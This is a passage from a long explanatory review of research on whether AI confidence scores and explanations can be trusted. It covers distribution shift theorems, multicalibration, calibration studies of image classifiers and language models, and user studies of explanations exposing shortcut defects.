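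In the example of the 1,000 scans, the error rate is 2% for the 90% of patients without implants and 82% for the 10% with them. If the neighbourhoods match these two groups, the ordinary average of the error rates is 10%, while the average with k = 2 is √(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82²), or 26%. If the developers had to keep the average with k = 2 to 10%, the system could be wrong about at most 32% of the patients with implants.

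Past data contain only one outcome per patient, which makes a squared error rate hard to estimate. Lee and Ren solve this by using pairs of patients for each neighbourhood. The chance that the ranges are wrong for both patients is the neighbourhood's error rate squared.

With a target of 10% and k = 2, at most a quarter of the neighbourhoods can have an error rate of 20% or more, compared with half under the ordinary guarantee. But the stronger guarantee doesn't identify which neighbourhoods these are, and the system could still be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 1% of patients.

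### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

All these guarantees require new patients to come from the same population as past ones. A hospital that buys a system often has many scans of its own but no confirmed diagnoses for them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that the hospital can't determine the system's accuracy from such scans unless it assumes something about how its patients differ from the earlier ones.

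Suppose a scan either has a certain shadow (input *a*) or doesn't (input *b*). At the hospital where the developers tested the classifier, half the patients are ill. The shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. The classifier labels a patient ill if there is a shadow and healthy if there isn't. Out of 1,000 patients, it correctly labels 450 of the 500 who are ill and 350 of the 500 who are healthy, so its accuracy is 80%.

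At the new hospital, 84% of the scans have the shadow, up from 60%. Local doctors may now be referring more people with shadows, in which case a person with a shadow is as likely to be ill as before. Statisticians call this a covariate shift, in which P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. Alternatively, an outbreak may have made the disease more common without changing its signs. That would be a label shift, in which P(x | y), the probability of each input given the label, stays fixed.

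| Per 1,000 patients at the new hospital | More referrals (covariate shift) | An outbreak (label shift) |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, ill | 630 | 810 |
| Shadow, healthy | 210 | 30 |
| No shadow, ill | 20 | 90 |
| No shadow, healthy | 140 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 88% |

In both cases the new hospital has 840 scans with the shadow and 160 without, and a million more scans would only confirm those proportions. The confidence scores can't distinguish the two cases either. If they were calibrated at the old hospital, they would be 75% for scans with the shadow and 87.5% for those without, and would average 77% at the new hospital in both cases. If the hospital makes no assumptions, the scans are consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

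Garg and colleagues state this in general form in their Proposition 1. Suppose someone knows perfectly both p_s(x, y), the distribution of inputs and labels in the old population, and p_t(x), the distribution of inputs in the new one. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new population if and only if their assumptions leave just one possibility for p_t(y | x), the probability of each label given the input in that population.

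The proof is short. If only one possibility remains, anyone can calculate the accuracy from it, as in either column of the table. If two remain, they differ on some inputs. On each of those inputs, one can choose a label that is more probable under the first possibility than under the second. A classifier that gives those labels is more accurate if the first possibility is true, but both fit the same data, so no calculation can settle which accuracy is right. (A particular classifier may escape this if its gains and losses happen to cancel out.)

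It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Estimation methods commonly assume that P(y | x) stays fixed, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026). Under this assumption, the hospital would estimate accuracy at 77%, which is 11 points too low if there has been an outbreak. The hospital usually cannot check the assumption with more scans, because the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data (*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

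A method that must fail on some shifts may still do well on common ones. Garg and colleagues proposed one that uses the old data to set a score threshold. If a model was right about 80% of the old cases, the threshold is the score that 80% of them exceeded. If only 65% of the new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, these estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the confidence scores. On four sets of images that included kinds of objects absent from the training data, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, so the estimates were least reliable for unfamiliar kinds of cases, where a hospital would most need a warning.

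Some confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital can replace an assumption. If one of the two explanations in the table is correct, 50 diagnoses would nearly always be enough to tell which, because about 65% of the patients would be ill under one explanation and 90% under the other.

Guarantees for each disease are harder to achieve. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied systems that list possible diagnoses and must include the right one often enough for every disease, including rare ones. They proved that without some link between the old and new populations, the necessary length of the lists can't be determined, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

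Han and colleagues also give a formula for the number of labels a hospital needs. Suppose there are ten possible diagnoses, and the hospital wants to be 95% sure that its lists will include the correct diagnosis for at least 90% of the patients with each disease. It needs at least 57 confirmed cases of each disease. With fewer, the method has to put that disease on every patient's list, which meets the guarantee but doesn't help identify who has the disease. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, finding 57 cases means testing about 57,000 people.

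### Multicalibration

If the developers of the system that gave 1,000 scans a score of 90% knew that implants mattered, they could easily correct the score to 18% for patients with implants and 98% for everyone else. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, extends this kind of correction to many groups at once.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define it as follows. Let *f(e)* be the score for case *e*, and let *F(e)* be 1 if the outcome it predicts occurs and 0 if not. Here the outcome is that the system is right. The scores are multicalibrated on a list of groups, to within a tolerance ε, if

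|average of f(e) in S − average of F(e) in S| ≤ ε

for every group *S* on the list. The groups can overlap. They can also refer to the scores themselves, as in "patients over 60 with a score of 90%", so that the definition covers ordinary calibration within a group too.

To achieve this, a developer looks for a group whose average score is too high or too low, corrects the scores in that group, and repeats. Correcting one group can make the average score wrong in another that overlaps with it, but the process still ends. Each correction reduces the average squared difference between scores and outcomes by at least an amount that depends on ε and the size of the group, and this average can't go below zero. In the implant example, it falls from 0.090 to 0.038 after the developer corrects the scores for patients with implants, and to 0.032 after the correction for everyone else.

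Multicalibrated scores can also remain correct under some shifts. Suppose half the patients at another hospital have implants. A system that gave everyone 90% would be right only 58% of the time there, but separate scores of 18% and 98% for the two groups would still be correct if the system did as well within each group as before. *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (2026) similarly proves that conformal prediction's guarantees for separate groups hold under any change in the mix of groups, as long as behaviour within each group stays the same.

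Roth and Tolbert use multicalibration to answer part of the reference class problem. They argue that two models that fit the records equally well can't keep giving different predictions for thousands of people once someone examines where the predictions differ. Such differences could otherwise make large prediction systems arbitrary.

Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital. For one group of 1,000 patients, one model gives a 40% chance and the other 20%. Whatever the actual rate is, at least one model must be wrong by 10 points or more. A developer who checks the outcomes for a sample of them can see which model to correct, and the correction makes that model more accurate. After repeated corrections, the two models rarely disagree by much. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, records of about 34,000 patients are enough to bring two fairly good models within five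 points of each other for 95% of patients.

This is a convincing reply to the worry about arbitrary models, but Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individuals. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that either will work elsewhere. In the ward-tag example, the two models agree on every patient's label and score at the first hospital, so a developer comparing them there would find no disagreement to investigate.

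Multicalibration also covers only the groups that developers list, and they can list a group only if they can identify which cases belong to it. If a hospital doesn't record which machine made each scan, and nobody can tell from the image, developers can't correct the scores for scans from an old machine.

They also need enough cases from each group. If a scan has 20 features, and a group is defined by whether each feature is present, absent or ignored, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible groups. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it also grows as the rarest group gets smaller. A group defined by the presence or absence of all 20 features contains, on average, about one patient in a million.

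Extending the list of groups without limit would give the guarantee for every individual. Lee and Ren show that a range is right often enough for each individual exactly when it is right often enough under every possible weighting of the patients, which includes every possible group. Developers can achieve multicalibration because they leave most groups off the list, but a failure region can lie among the groups they omit.

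### Where the missing assumption can come from

These theorems support the critics' claim that a record of past success isn't enough. Applying the record to a particular kind of patient or a new hospital requires an assumption that the record doesn't establish. But the theorems are worst-case results, proving that no method works for every population. They don't establish how often a given method fails in practice.

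They also don't prove that the assumption must come from understanding how the model works. The classifier that looks for a shadow is easy to understand, but the new hospital still can't tell whether its accuracy is 77% or 88%. Garg and colleagues assume that the person estimating accuracy already has the model, so their result would hold even if that person knew everything about its internal computation. The hospital needs to know why more of its scans have shadows, and a doctor who has heard about an outbreak might know that without ever having seen the model.

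However, understanding the model can reduce how much the hospital has to assume. Scans from two hospitals may differ in thousands of ways. If a model uses only the shadow, its accuracy depends only on how many patients have shadows and how often people with and without them are ill, so the hospital can ignore every other difference. Garg and colleagues make the related point that if a set of features contains all the information in the scan about the disease, it is enough to assume that the relationship between those features and the disease has stayed the same.

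An explanation can also suggest which groups to list, such as patients whose ward tag and lesion point to different diagnoses, but developers can find such groups without one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes training a second model to predict where the original one fails, using cases from the new setting whose correct labels are known. Nobody needs to know why the original model makes its mistakes. This is practical for a hospital that can confirm enough diagnoses before relying on the system. Where nobody can get those labels in time, developers have to use what they know about the model, the disease and the setting to judge whether the scores will still be reliable.

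## Measurements of confidence when the data change

The impossibility theorems show that no method works for every change in the data, but a hospital or company faces particular changes. Researchers study the effects of such changes by calibrating a model on one set of cases and testing it on a different set whose answers they know. Confidence scores often become much too high on the new data, but some models' scores become better calibrated.

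### Image classifiers

In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, meaning their scores were higher than their accuracy. They proposed a correction called temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw numbers by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities. For example, raw numbers of 2.2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" give a score of 90%. Dividing them by *T* = 2 gives 1.1 and 0, which lowers the score to 75% without changing the label. Developers choose the *T* that best fits a set of cases with known answers.

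In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested models on shifted data. Calibration got worse, and temperature scaling that worked on familiar data often failed under even a moderate shift.

Long training may be one source of overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked two image classifiers and a language model during training. All three were best calibrated early on. After that, accuracy improved only slightly and calibration error grew. One of the image classifiers had its lowest calibration error after 60 of 200 passes through the training data.

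Some newer classifiers have the opposite fault of giving scores that are too low. Hekler and colleagues found this in three recent designs when they compared them with three older ones on ImageNet photographs. The most accurate example they describe, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094. An older classifier, the Vision Transformer, classified 81.8% correctly and had an ECE of 0.038.

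They then damaged the photographs in 19 ways, such as adding fog or blur, at five levels of severity. Every classifier became less accurate. As the damage increased, calibration error rose for the older classifiers but fell for the newer ones. The same happened on undamaged photographs that other researchers had collected later by ImageNet's original procedure, where the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older classifiers and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

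Calibration can improve while accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier labels 86% of familiar photographs correctly and gives them an average confidence score of 77%. On damaged photographs, its accuracy drops to 72% and its average score to 70%. Because confidence started too low and fell less than accuracy, the gap between them shrinks from nine points to two.

Correcting this classifier's scores could also do harm. Calibrating it on familiar photographs would raise its scores by about nine points. If the correction added as much on damaged photographs, the average score there would be 79%, which is seven points too high.

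Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. Corrections also helped on the later photographs, but they worsened calibration on a set of harder photographs that researchers had chosen because an older classifier got them wrong. Temperature scaling increased the ECE of EVA, another recent classifier, by 0.018 at the fourth level of damage and by 0.034 at the fifth. Corrections still helped two of the older classifiers on both new sets of photographs.

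These results are good evidence that calibration doesn't always get worse on new data, but they may not extend to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues adapted classifiers to medical images and then degraded the skin images, calibration error rose as accuracy fell, even for the newer designs. They suggest that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar photographs; medical datasets are usually much smaller.

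Artificial damage may also differ from the changes that hospitals encounter. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks. They trained some to judge breast density on images from one type of mammography scanner and tested them on images from other types. For other tasks, they trained classifiers on retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India and France, or trained them on tissue slides from three hospitals and tested them on slides from two more.

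The researchers trained 240 of the classifiers from scratch and adapted the other 180 from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. The adapted classifiers were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the researchers used. Averaging the outputs of three classifiers also helped. Training methods designed to limit overconfidence helped when the scores were not corrected afterwards, and one combination halved the ECE on two tasks. These methods made no consistent difference once the researchers corrected the scores.

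For a single classifier, the best correction Roschewitz and colleagues found was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to choose *T*. They added about a tenth as many textures as ordinary images and treated every label as equally likely for the textures. This favours a higher *T* and therefore lower scores. It worked at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data, even on medical images that look nothing like the textures. But with groups of classifiers, the textures often made calibration worse, and applying ordinary temperature scaling to each classifier before averaging worked better.

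In five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted data came with worse calibration on familiar data. Temperature scaling illustrates the reason, since a single *T* lowers the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images alike. A hospital would have to judge how much its images are likely to change before deciding whether to accept worse calibration on familiar ones. But it could improve calibration on shifted data without any explanation of the classifiers' decisions.

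The results for satellite images are much worse. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one, a simple baseline, on neither. They trained a small classifier on each encoder's output, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

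| | Clear images | Moderate cloud (level 3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all encoders | 84% | 34% |
| ECE, satellite encoders | 0.034 | 0.400 |
| ECE, ordinary-photograph encoders | 0.038 | 0.241 |

Temperature scaling did not improve calibration under cloud, leaving the ECE at 0.403 and 0.251. A different type of classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A developer could not have avoided the problem by choosing the encoder that was best calibrated on clear images, because the rank correlation between calibration on clear images and under moderate cloud was only 0.07.

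Discrimination also failed. With clear images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers made a system more accurate on the rest, but this benefit shrank to nothing as clouds or noise increased. At the highest level, clouds cover the whole image, so an accuracy of 15% is understandable, but many confidence scores stayed high when almost nothing was visible. Motion blur was less harmful. At the middle level, average accuracy was still 66%, and 13 of the 16 encoders had an ECE below 0.2.

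Hekler's and Lehmann's teams got different calibration results, but both found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. Initially underconfident classifiers therefore became better calibrated, while well-calibrated ones became overconfident. A developer can measure initial calibration on familiar data, but not how far a future change in the data will move the scores.

### Language models

New data is harder to define for language models, because developers train them on so much text. Researchers usually adjust a model's confidence on one kind of question and test it on another.

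In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning through a problem. Before reasoning, the model had no answer to judge, so the researchers rewarded it for accurately predicting the share of its attempts at the problem that would succeed. After reasoning, it had a specific answer, so they rewarded high confidence if that answer was right and low confidence if it was wrong. They trained the models on 30,000 mathematics problems.

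The researchers then tested the models on new mathematics problems and on three kinds of question that were not part of this training: difficult science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and short factual questions (SimpleQA), which both models nearly always got wrong. These are the results for the larger model, which has 30 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). CALIBER's scores are those stated after reasoning.

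| ECE / AUROC | Mathematics (familiar) | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to answer correctly | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.942 / 0.506 |
| Trained to state confidence only before reasoning | 0.023 / 0.508 | 0.190 / 0.571 | 0.183 / 0.495 | 0.756 / 0.487 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |
| CALIBER's accuracy | 82% | 58% | 57% | 5% |

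The model that stated its confidence only before reasoning resembles the Flat system, which gave every scan a score of 90%. On mathematics, the model's calibration was nearly perfect, but its AUROC was close to chance. Finlay and colleagues say this is what one would expect if the model gave almost the same score to every problem. A constant score that matches average accuracy stops matching when that average changes, and on SimpleQA the model's ECE rose to 0.756.

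CALIBER's results on GPQA are strong evidence that confidence can adjust to unfamiliar questions. Accuracy fell from 82% to 58%, but the expected calibration error was only 0.025, so average confidence must have been within 2.5 points of 58%. On TriviaQA, calibration was worse than on mathematics, but the confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

On SimpleQA, a much harder test, only 5% of the answers were right, while the ECE implies an average confidence between 35% and 45%. The scores still helped somewhat to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.673. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model did less well on GPQA. Its ECE was a moderate 0.093, but its AUROC of 0.585 was not much better than chance, so its scores would have given a user little help in deciding which answers to check.

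Swapping the rewards for the two confidence statements raised the larger model's ECE on GPQA from 0.025 to 0.143. Reasoning gave the smaller model some evidence about whether its answers were right. On average, its confidence on the unfamiliar questions rose by 5.0 points after reasoning that led to a right answer and fell by 3.6 points after reasoning that led to a wrong one.

Agreement among repeated answers needs no training of this kind. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured it for nine fairly small reasoning models on mathematics and general questions. They sampled 100 extra answers to each question and used the share that matched the original answer as that answer's confidence score. The average ECE was 0.090 and the AUROC 0.836. Token probabilities did worse on both measures (0.197 and 0.655),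 and stated confidence did worse still (0.268 and 0.635).

Generating 100 answers to every question is expensive, so Zollo and colleagues also trained a small predictor to estimate agreement from a single answer. On familiar data its ECE was 0.083, but its AUROC was only 0.685. They then moved it between different sets of questions:

| ECE | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, different set | General questions, same set | General questions, different set |
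|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |
| Predictor of agreement | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |

Agreement hardly changed, because the researchers computed it separately for each question instead of fitting it to an earlier set. A correction fitted to token probabilities on one set of mathematics problems made the probabilities on the other set worse than they were without it, though it still helped on general questions. Temperature scaling similarly made some image classifiers' probabilities worse than no correction.

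Zollo and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one). It reflects discrimination as well as calibration, and lower is better. Averaged over changes of language, mathematics problems and general questions, the score was 0.109 for agreement, 0.170 for the predictor, 0.204 for uncorrected token probabilities and 0.251 for stated confidence. Agreement therefore remained the most useful signal on unfamiliar questions, although it can't detect errors that a model makes every time.

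These language models are all much smaller than the leading ones, for which comparable figures are rarer. A partial exception is the test of ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, where the model was severely overconfident but its estimates still helped to rank the problems.

### Errors on easy questions

Leading models also make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions in groups of four similar versions. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. When people tried one question from each group, 90.8% of their answers were right.

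The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. Its chance of answering all four versions of a question correctly four times each was 92.4%. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

The closest evidence on whether the models' confidence gave any warning of these errors is how often their wrong answers expressed doubt or offered alternatives. Kelly and colleagues had another language model look for such hedging in one wrong answer for each question that a model failed. It found hedging in 39% of the cases for Anthropic's models, 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge found it in 26%, 10% and 6%. Most wrong answers therefore contained no visible warning. Even the higher rates may not be useful, because the researchers didn't measure hedging in right answers. If a model hedges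 just as often when it is right, its hedging doesn't help anyone find the errors.

Repeating a question would not reliably expose the errors either. GPT-6.2 Astra was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and had a 2.1% chance of getting a question wrong four times in a row, so nearly all its errors were on questions it kept getting wrong. Checking for agreement would catch those errors only if the wrong answers differed. Across all the models, about half the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

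The errors were also hard to predict from similar questions. If a model failed one version, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three versions in a combined 11 of 324.

A user's own sense of difficulty is a poor guide too. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Misperceived images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who knew that the models have weak visual perception could have predicted the general area of most failures, but not which one version in the spatial group would be difficult.

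### Changes that nobody has tested

Researchers can measure confidence only under changes they have thought of or already have data for. Lehmann and colleagues tested clouds, noise and blur, but not rotated images or changes of scale. Roschewitz and colleagues used real differences between hospitals and scanners, but a hospital may buy a scanner that none of their datasets includes. *Humanity's First Exam* partly avoids this problem by starting from mistakes that users had posted on social media. However, it includes only questions that at least one model in its trials had failed, so its error rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

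Most of the figures are also averages over a whole dataset, so they can hide failures in small groups such as patients with implants.

A hospital can still use these studies to choose a method, such as averaging several classifiers adapted from foundation models, that has held up under similar changes. It would then need to check the scores against its own confirmed diagnoses, and again when its equipment or patients change.

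## Tests of whether explanations expose a model's defects

A hospital must collect its own diagnoses before it can check a system against them. An explanation could reveal a problem earlier if it led someone to notice a shortcut such as the ward tag. To test this, researchers deliberately build a defect into a model, show people explanations of its decisions, and count how many notice the defect. They also need to show people explanations from a sound model, because someone who objects to every model will catch all the bad ones.

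In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers took recordings of happy, angry, sad and neutral speech and added a cough to every happy one, so that a classifier could use the cough as a shortcut. Their classifier separated happy speech from the rest with an AUROC of 0.761 on the original recordings and 0.943 on the recordings with coughs. Someone choosing between the two versions by test results would have picked the one that probably relied on coughs. This can also happen by accident, because test data often contain the same misleading patterns as training data (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

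### Wolves, census data and hospital tags

In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs they had chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with the parts of each photograph that had most influenced the prediction. Ten students trusted the classifier before seeing these explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a feature it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

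This is encouraging, but 12 of the students had thought of snow without any help. None of them saw a classifier that worked properly, so the explanations may have made them more suspicious in general. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a rerun with better controls, in which people studied a biased classifier's answers and then predicted its answers to new photographs. Some saw explanations, some saw none, and some saw uninformative ones. The people who saw uninformative explanations made worse predictions than those who saw none.

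Professionals can also go wrong with explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use two popular tools to look for common faults. One tool draws a readable model as a set of curves, and the other, SHAP, computes feature weights. Eleven data scientists at Microsoft used charts from these tools to inspect a model that predicted income from 1994 census data. A fault in the data can appear as an oddity in a chart. For example, if someone has replaced missing ages with the average age, predicted income might jump at that age.

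*Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that charts explaining a model sometimes helped people find missing values, but people often misread the charts and trusted them too much. Some made up stories to account for the oddities. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the charts so that the explanations made no sense. A survey of 197 data scientists found similar confusion.

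That study didn't establish whether the data scientists would have done better without the tools, but a later experiment compared performance with and without them. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found that 119 practitioners were 17% less accurate about the data and the model when they had access to interpretability tools, and spent about a fifth as much time on the task. Perhaps a chart made them feel they had already done the checking.

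People who inspect a model often don't know which defect to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images in one category. They counted a model as defective if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that category once the same feature was added to them, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

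The researchers then compared the models' heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On images with the tag, heatmaps from the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the defective hand model, but they also scored 0.46 to 0.61 for the sound model, which ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. The method that was best at highlighting the tag in the defective model also gave the worst false alarms. Images without a tag had nothing to highlight. No method dealt reliably with the blur.

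Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Some had a warning about possible shortcuts and others didn't. These were the median ratings:

| | No warning, sound model | No warning, defective model | Warning, sound model | Warning, defective model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
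| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only concept scores worked, and only with a warning. Concept scores measure how much the output depends on something the user names, such as stripes. The conclusion is a little harsher than the medians suggest, because even without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the defective model's median rating by a point and left the sound model's unchanged. But that lower rating was 3, the middle of the scale, and a hospital that was neutral about a defective model might well install it. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to measure detection and suggests that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

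### Irrelevant details and recurring concepts

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested whether accurate but irrelevant information can hide a model's defect. They built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time.

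Eighty-three participants each judged whether eight candidates would pass. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and basic facts about its origin. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two. Twelve of the 28 people in the first group noticed problems with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group fully worked out the model's rule.

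Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature weights, which would have shown that only race and gender mattered. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that extra detail can reduce suspicion, but not that a faithful explanation would have failed. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) instead tested parole decisions with charts that showed a model's overall bias and how much each feature added to it. It reports that decisions became fairer. People in a pilot understood both parts of the chart, though they struggled with a note about the bias's effects on people. But designers can draw such a chart only if they already suspect bias, much like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned.

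People are fairly good at spotting a wrong explanation when they know what a right one looks like. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed 713 people blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly marked the region that had led a model to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. On average, their final boxes covered about 80% of the face when the model's box had been right and 69% when it had been wrong. Confirming every correct box would have given 100%, so participants also moved some boxes that were right. They all knew what a face looks like, but a radiologist may not know that the corner of a scan matters.

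A newer approach looks for patterns across many explanations, so that people don't have to think of the shortcut themselves. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the moments in each recording that best explained a classifier's decision. AI models then captioned these clips and listed the recurring concepts. If "laughter" recurs in the explanations for "applause", a person can see that something is wrong. The method reliably uncovered the shortcuts the classifiers had learned. This improves on showing people one heatmap at a time, but someone still has to judge whether each concept is a legitimate basis for the decision. A patient's position on the scanning table may be harder to recognize as a shortcut than laughter.

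### What feature weights can't tell you

Inspectors often want to know what a model would do if an input changed, such as whether erasing the tag would change the diagnosis or whether a higher income would get the applicant a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of the most popular kinds of feature weights can be no better than guessing for answering such questions.

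Their theorem is about methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. A method is complete if the weights add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f

Here φ₁ to φ_p are the weights of the *p* features, and f(x) is the output for the case *x*. A method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate contributions from each feature, the method gives each feature the weight it would have had alone.

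Suppose a bank's model gives the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, based only on income. The applicant earns $50,000. Half of the comparison cases earn $30,000 and half earn $90,000. Here are three models the bank might have:

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 20% | 20% | 45% |
| $45,000 | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| $50,000 (the applicant) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
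| $55,000 | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| $90,000 | 40% | 40% | 55% |
| Average over comparison cases | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| SHAP weight of income | +20 points | +20 points | 0 |

When a model uses only one feature, that feature's weight is the applicant's score minus the average score. Income has a weight of +20 points in both models A and B, but earning $5,000 more would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B. Model C produces the same scores as A for incomes from $45,000 to $55,000, but income has a weight of zero, so someone might conclude that income doesn't matter.

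Suppose a loan officer sees "+20" and has to say whether a raise would lower the score. If she answers "yes" with probability *h*, she is right with probability *h* under model B and 1 − *h* under model A. These always add up to one, as they would if she tossed a coin without looking at the weight. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any two ways a model might behave near a case, there are two models that behave in those ways but have the same weight. The trick is to bend the model somewhere else, as in the rows for $30,000 and $90,000. In their notation, every test that uses only the weight satisfies

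specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out, each for the least favourable model.

Like the theorems about confidence scores, this is a worst-case result. It holds only for classes of models flexible enough to behave this way, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, performed close to chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but none did well on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which few inspectors would want to do, but the theorem also covers groups of features.

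The loan officer can avoid the problem by entering $55,000 and seeing what the model outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 such queries would detect more than 90% of the models that respond to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

Another difficulty is that *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. At the first hospital in the ward-tag example, training might produce the tag model one day and the sign model the next. A faithful ranking puts the tag first for the tag model and the lesion first for the sign model, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked.

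### Searching for the errors themselves

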